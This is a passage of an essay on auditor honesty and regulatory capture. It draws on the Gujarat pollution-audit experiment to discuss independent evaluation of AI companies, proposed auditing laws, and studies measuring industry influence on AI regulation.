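The best experimental evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from pollution control in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen.

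For two years the researchers changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so an auditor could not win more work by pleasing the owner, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had other technicians repeat some of the measurements (back-checks), and later paid auditors more for accurate reports. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

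Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new system eliminated most of these false reports. It also led the factories to pollute less, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The drop in pollution matters more to people living nearby, but owners could have ignored the more accurate reports if they had not expected the regulator to act on them.

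Back-checks can work even if they cover only a small share of reports. Suppose technicians repeat 20% of an auditor's measurements. An auditor who falsifies one measurement has an 80% chance of going undetected, but an auditor who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance (0.8^10).

The trial does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still have copied last year's figures if nobody had checked the work. Many of the old reports also appear to have been deliberately falsified, and auditors can stop lying when they no longer profit from it. Sincere bias, like that of the fixed-fee agents in the valuation experiments, may be harder to remove.

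AI would be harder to audit than factory smoke, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, while two technicians measuring the same smoke should get similar readings. Gujarat also had many factories and enough auditors to assign them at random. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and few outside organisations have the skills to test them. If there were only three qualified evaluators, a company would soon be assigned the same one again. Evaluators could still be paid from a common fund, and a second team could repeat part of each evaluation.

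### What companies and legislators have proposed

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. Evaluators who are there every day could notice problems that a team visiting for six days would miss. This would address METR's old complaint about access if the companies turn their promises into contracts they cannot easily end.

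The promises alone do not create anything like the Gujarat system. A company that invites evaluators in can choose whom to invite and can withdraw the invitation. Evaluators who share an office with developers may also come to share their view of what is normal, the kind of influence Kwak described in bank regulators. Rotating evaluators regularly would help with this, as would having an outside body choose and pay them.

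The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month provides for external auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dislikes an auditor's conclusions can presumably replace the auditor or leave the accord. Unless someone else appoints the auditors, each company will choose and pay its own, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system.

Others have proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that a government could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of, for example, 1,000 companies. The companies would cover at least some of the cost by buying the regulators' services. But it also warns that private regulators might help their clients cheat, because they would be competing for the clients' business. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before 2008.

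*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents capture as one reason to avoid a central government regulator. But the risk is at least as great for private regulators, because a company they annoy can take its business elsewhere, which is not usually a concern for civil servants.

In 2025, California legislators considered two bills on outside checks of AI. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given some legal protection to developers who obtained a certificate. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Registration makes it easier to punish an auditor who lies. But both bills would have let developers choose who checked their work. The old Gujarat system also let clients choose their auditors, which gave the auditors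 a reason to please them.

### Counting industry's influence on AI rules

Regulators have reasons to depend on companies even though they don't compete for clients. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features of AI that make capture more likely, though they aren't evidence that it has happened: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

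*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems politicians discuss), 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Seven thought officials might defer to AI companies because of the companies' status. The interviews show what these experts worry about, but not how often this influence changes a law.

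In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies might capture regulation, including lobbying, political donations and sponsoring research. They then recorded 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

The number is easy to misread because it combines two groups of articles that gave very different results. Birhane and colleagues took 25 articles from their own collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation, mostly from around the time of international AI summits.

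| | 25 articles collected for being about capture | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention people moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

Many of the 27 items, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or publicly complaining about unfair rules, would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily influenced the regulator. A minister who repeats a company's argument may have found it convincing. The argument that rules hold back innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, is sometimes correct.

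The coding also required judgement. Two members of the research team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same items for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final list. Unlike Barnes and Bero's assessors, these readers had helped to design the study and knew what they were looking for.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these tactics changed a rule. They nevertheless call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which the count alone cannot justify. Individual cases are stronger evidence than the count. Among the ten instances of people moving between government and industry, four involved officials in the United States and Britain who kept a stake in a company while in public office, which is a clear conflict of interest.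 The paper also cites critics of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, who say that successive drafts weakened it until its protections for human rights became optional. Someone who wanted to prove capture could compare those drafts with what companies had asked for.

Companies also have many opportunities to speak to legislators. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They may not all have defended the industry, since one hearing was devoted to insiders' perspectives. But senators who hear mainly from people who build AI may learn little about the problems of people who only have it used on them.

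### Who brings evidence to regulators

When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite and consider public comments. A company could try to overwhelm the agency with technical material that nobody else can check, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They counted the sources each comment cited and compared comments of equal length.

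| Who wrote the comment | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Businesses cited less than half as many sources as universities or civil society organisations, and mostly cited websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture AI regulators through public comments alone.

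This is good evidence against one version of the theory, but it does not rule out others. A company that can meet officials in private has less need to write a well-referenced comment. Many companies also speak through trade associations, which cited about two thirds more sources than businesses did and relied more on laws and government documents. Citation counts also do not measure how much technical information a comment contains, because a company can describe its own systems without citing anything.

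Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations of various kinds, including universities and campaign groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. A regulator that wants balanced evidence should therefore check who produced it, as well as whether a company submitted it.

The researchers used AI models from Google and Anthropic to find and classify many of the citations, so two AI companies' products helped measure the industry's behaviour. This is a small worry, because the researchers tested the models' work against documents they had coded by hand. A more serious limitation is that they could not tell whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule.

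### Consultation and capture

Companies can reasonably reply to much of this that regulators need to know how AI systems work, and that the people who build them often know best. A rule written without their help might require a test that doesn't exist or ban something harmless. On this view, meetings between companies and officials are a normal part of government, and it would be absurd to count every one as capture.

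The reply is correct but incomplete. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Agreement between a company and a regulator doesn't prove capture, since the company may be right. Agencies also don't always do what the people they consult want. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues also describe, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them.

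But regulators' need for companies' knowledge also makes them vulnerable. If only the company knows how often a model misbehaves, an official may follow its advice because there is no other. Even if the company's figures are accurate, it can choose which ones to provide. Consultation is much safer when regulators can compare the company's account with someone else's, or demand the underlying records. The committee that judged cigarettes in 1964 accepted data from the tobacco industry, but it had thousands of independent studies to compare them with.

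AI regulators have fewer independent studies to draw on, so they need their own technical staff, as *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* recommends. They can also hire outside experts. The European AI Office, for example, has contracted METR to advise it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on them for access to their unreleased models.
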